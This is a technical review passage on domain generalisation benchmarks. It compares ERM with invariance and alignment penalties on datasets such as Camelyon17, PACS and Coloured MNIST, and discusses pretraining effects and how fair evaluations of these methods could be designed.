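WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020, reserves separate environments for validation. One of its data sets, Camelyon17, contains 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals supply the training data, one the validation data and one the test data. This split avoids tuning on the test hospital, but it relies on accuracy at one new hospital predicting accuracy at another. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) reports essentially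 no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and accuracy at the test hospital.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

On the standard image collections, the methods for the three criteria still do not beat ERM. Nguyen and colleagues list results for ResNet-50 under training validation, averaged over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. ERM scores 59.8%, CORAL 58.1%, DANN and IRM 52.2% each, and MMD 51.1%. CORAL no longer has the small lead it had in DomainBed. The best ResNet-50 method in their table, SAGM, scores 61.9%. It looks for a solution where small changes to the network's parameters hardly affect the training loss, and it does not compare environments. ERM also averages 61.9% with a newer network, DeiT-S, although its accuracy on Terra Incognita is five points lower than with ResNet-50.

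Gains of one or two points are also hard to trust when the scores come from different papers. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM on Terra Incognita and obtained 49.0%, compared with 46.1% in an earlier benchmark. ERM with an information bottleneck scored 50.3% in the rerun, down from its original score of 56.4%.

Independence methods have done somewhat better on data other than photographs. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several types of input, such as video with sound. The tasks were recognising actions, diagnosing faults in motors and judging sentiment. One method they tested, JAT, applies DANN's gradient reversal to the features of each input type and to the combined features. When there were several training environments, and under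 training validation, JAT's average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than ERM's in all ten combinations of data and input types.

MOOSA, which trains the network on additional tasks such as translating one type of input into another, did better than JAT in nine of the ten cases, so these results do not show that aligning environments is the best way to get such gains. All methods also did far worse than a network trained on the test environment itself. For actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters, the best method reached 71%, compared with about 92% for that network.

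GOOD's *Leaderboard* reports another favourable result for DANN, on predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV. When the environments differ in the size of the molecules, DANN scores 62.4 against ERM's 59.2 on one split and 65.2 against 61.9 on another. With ten runs per method, each gap is nearly three standard errors. When the environments differ in the molecules' core structure, DANN scores slightly lower than ERM. Since the leaderboard compares many methods on many splits, some of DANN's lead may be due to chance.

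### Criteria that do not match the data

The gains may be small because the benchmarks contain a different kind of shift from the one the penalties address. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. In diversity shift, which dominates PACS and VLCS, each environment covers its own range of inputs, such as sketches or photographs. In correlation shift, as in Coloured MNIST, a feature's relation to the label changes. A penalty can detect a changing correlation by comparing the training environments, but this comparison does not determine how an encoder should represent a drawing style that none of them contains.

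Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all their data sets except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes which images occur but probably does not affect the correct label for a given image. If so, the change between environments is pure covariate shift, where IRM has nothing to remove.

Clean labels may also reduce the advantage of these methods. Qiao and Low, in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, find that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious correlations, while domain generalisation methods are more robust to it. Coloured MNIST is an extreme case of label noise because many of its labels are flipped. However, Qiao and Low find no clear evidence that this robustness improves accuracy on standard benchmarks.

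Differences in label frequencies allow a more direct test of the mismatch explanation. Galstyan and colleagues note that these differences are large in Terra Incognita, so independence methods should do badly there and separation methods should have an advantage. In DomainBed, however, when models were selected by training-domain validation, CORAL scored 47.6%, DANN 46.7%, ERM 46.1% and CDANN 45.8%. The standard errors are as large as 1.8 points, so these results neither support nor refute the prediction. This selection method may also have favoured penalties too weak to have much effect.

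Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shifts in DomainBed are subtle and involve many features at once, which makes spurious features harder to identify than when colour is the only one. Even with colour, a penalty can help only slightly. In one of their Coloured MNIST experiments, IRM's lead over ERM fell from 3 points with 500 training images to 1 point with 2,000.

### Penalties that fail outside the training environments

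A penalty may also fail to produce the intended property. In the controlled digit experiments of Federici and colleagues, some networks did not come close to satisfying their criterion even on the training data. Galstyan and colleagues compared four error rates for each trained model to examine another possible failure, in which a network becomes invariant across the training environments but not beyond them.

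- **Training error.** If this is high, the model has not learned the task, perhaps because the penalty is too strong.
- **The lowest test error that a new classifier can reach on the model's features**, when it learns from labelled test data. If this is much higher than the training error, the encoder does not separate the classes in the test environment.
- **The test error of a single classifier that learns from training and test data together.** A further increase means that the same features indicate different labels in training and testing.
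- **The model's actual test error.** Any remaining increase comes from the classifier that the model learned, because a better one exists for the same features.

They also trained classifiers to identify the environment from the features, first among the training environments and then with unseen environments included. All the new classifiers were linear, like the models' original classifiers.

On a version of Coloured MNIST in which every environment gives each digit a different random colour, the features from every method, including ERM, carried little information about which training environment an image came from. The unseen environment was still easy to identify, and the error there was usually above 80%. Most of that error came from the last two sources, so the encoder had separated the digits but the learned classifier did not fit the unseen environment.

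Only an HSIC penalty on environment information succeeded. With a suitable weight, it made all the environments indistinguishable and reduced the error to 9%, the same as in training. This may be because HSIC can detect differences that a linear classifier misses, so the penalty still had differences to reduce when a linear classifier already could not distinguish the training environments.

Camelyon17 showed the opposite pattern. The features were about as similar between training and unseen hospitals as among the training hospitals, but this similarity was unrelated to accuracy. The largest part of the error was usually of the second kind, meaning that even a new classifier could not separate tumours from healthy tissue well in the unseen hospital. As ordinary training made the hospitals harder to distinguish, the two classes in the unseen hospital also became harder to separate. Both classes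 are equally common in every hospital, so differing label frequencies cannot explain this failure.

Vuong and colleagues suggest why alignment could have this effect. To generalise, an encoder must keep all the input's information about the stable features. A penalty that makes a few training environments look alike can cause the encoder to discard some of this information, even if the lost part hardly matters for the training labels. They argue that ensembles, which combine several trained networks, are more likely to keep this information. They also point to SWAD, which averages a network's parameters during training and beats ERM by a large margin.

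Galstyan and colleagues then tried to avoid the damage by freezing the encoder. They trained only a linear classifier on the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images.

| Model on Camelyon17 | Test error |
|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from random parameters | 28.7% |
| ERM, fixed pretrained encoder | 7.7% |
| ERM, fixed pretrained encoder, no weight decay | 7.0% |
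| IRM, fixed pretrained encoder | 8.1% |
| Estimated best linear classifier for the fixed encoder | 6.2% |

The fixed encoder left the hospitals easy to tell apart, so good accuracy in a new hospital does not require independence. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the fall from 28.7% to 7.7% does not measure the harm done by invariance. With the encoder fixed, IRM could gain at most two points, and it did slightly worse than ERM.

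### Features that pretraining already supplies

Large pretrained networks leave little room for improvement on some older benchmarks. On PACS, ERM with ResNet-50 scored 85.5% in DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. ERM scored 95.0% with a medium-sized version and 96.7% with a version that divides images into smaller patches.

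The paper also gave the classifier a description of each environment's style, such as "a pencil sketch". With the second version, this raised accuracy only from 96.7% to 96.8%, and the benefit tended to shrink as models became more capable. The method uses information about the environment instead of removing it, so it tests none of the three criteria, but the result shows how little room for improvement is left. Similarly, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* attributes the near-equal scores of its fine-tuned networks on PACS photographs to pretraining on similar images.

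Pretraining can fail to help on some images even when average accuracy is high. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) measured how closely CLIP associated each test image with the text of its correct label before any further training. They then trained the network on the other environments and tested it on these images. Accuracy was almost zero for some of the images with the weakest association and nearly perfect for those with the strongest. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar image predicted accuracy much less well.

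Teterwak and colleagues used this measure to split each of five DomainBed data sets in two. All the methods they tested did poorly on the images with weak associations. On the other images, some methods did better than a model trained on the test environment itself. Some of the images with weak associations may have wrong labels. The researchers discarded the very weakest for this reason, but mislabelled images probably remain just above the cut-off.

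The study is good evidence that recent benchmark scores depend heavily on pretraining. Since it concentrates on methods designed for CLIP, it does not show that the three criteria are useless for large models. The images with weak associations would test the criteria better than the full benchmarks, where ERM already scores close to the maximum.

### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

A benchmark can also favour ERM because using spurious features does not lower accuracy in its test environments. Researchers can check this by plotting many models' accuracy on new data from the training environments against their accuracy in the test environment. On Coloured MNIST, the colour rule does better than the digit rule in the training environments and worse in the test environment. On many other benchmarks, models that do better in the training environments also do better in the test environment,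 a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they examined, which included some from DomainBed and WILDS according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, showed accuracy on the line. They conclude that such data sets are unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations, and that ERM's success on them is not evidence of such robustness.

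The same pattern could also mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, in which case ERM is usually a good choice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched the test data of common benchmarks for groups of images on which better training accuracy goes with worse test accuracy. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test data. A search over many possible groups could find a few such images by chance, so the groups' size and recognisable themes are stronger evidence than their existence.

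A single environment can determine whether a benchmark penalises spurious features. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth environment to Coloured MNIST. When colour in the new environment had the same misleading relation to the label as in the hardest test environment, the accuracy gap between that test environment and the others became much smaller. When colour instead agreed with the label in 70% of the new images, the gap remained large.

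Methods can differ greatly on benchmarks where relying on spurious features lowers accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used three such data sets, with only a few unlabelled test inputs available for training. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes the weakness of DANN and MMD to matching overall input distributions, which can align backgrounds or colours instead of the objects. Its own method, which does not match these distributions, improved on ERM's accuracy by 38.9% on pictures of birds against land or water. Methods that score similarly on DomainBed may therefore perform differently under a harmful shift.

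### What a fair test would need

A test of the three criteria should start with data whose causal structure is known from how the data arose. Retinal photographs, for example, are anti-causal, so the theory predicts that separation will do best. The test also needs datasets from the other two families of causal structure. In every dataset, label frequencies should differ between environments, because otherwise separation implies the other two criteria. Researchers should also confirm that relying on the spurious feature lowers accuracy in the test environment.

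After training, benchmark studies should measure how far each representation violates each criterion, including in unseen environments. One way is to freeze the encoder and train new predictors on its features. Discriminators like those in DANN and CDANN estimate the violations of independence and separation, respectively. To estimate the violation of sufficiency, they can subtract the cross-entropy of predicting Y from Z and E from the cross-entropy of predicting Y from Z alone.

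If the estimates of the three violations are far from satisfying the equation that links them, at least one predictor is too weak or has too little data. The predictors should not all be linear, since a linear predictor can miss some of the dependence. These measurements use test labels, so they can explain a result but must not influence the choice of model.

Researchers should fix the rule for choosing the penalty weight λ before they see any test results. Validation environments separate from both training and test data are the natural choice, but the Camelyon17 results show that a single one can be a poor guide. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends testing each trained model in several environments, and pretraining without labels to limit leaks of test information. Every method, including ERM, should start from the same pretrained network and be tuned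 over the same number of settings. If researchers also report accuracy for every value of λ they try, readers can see whether a poor score comes from the criterion or from the rule used to choose λ.
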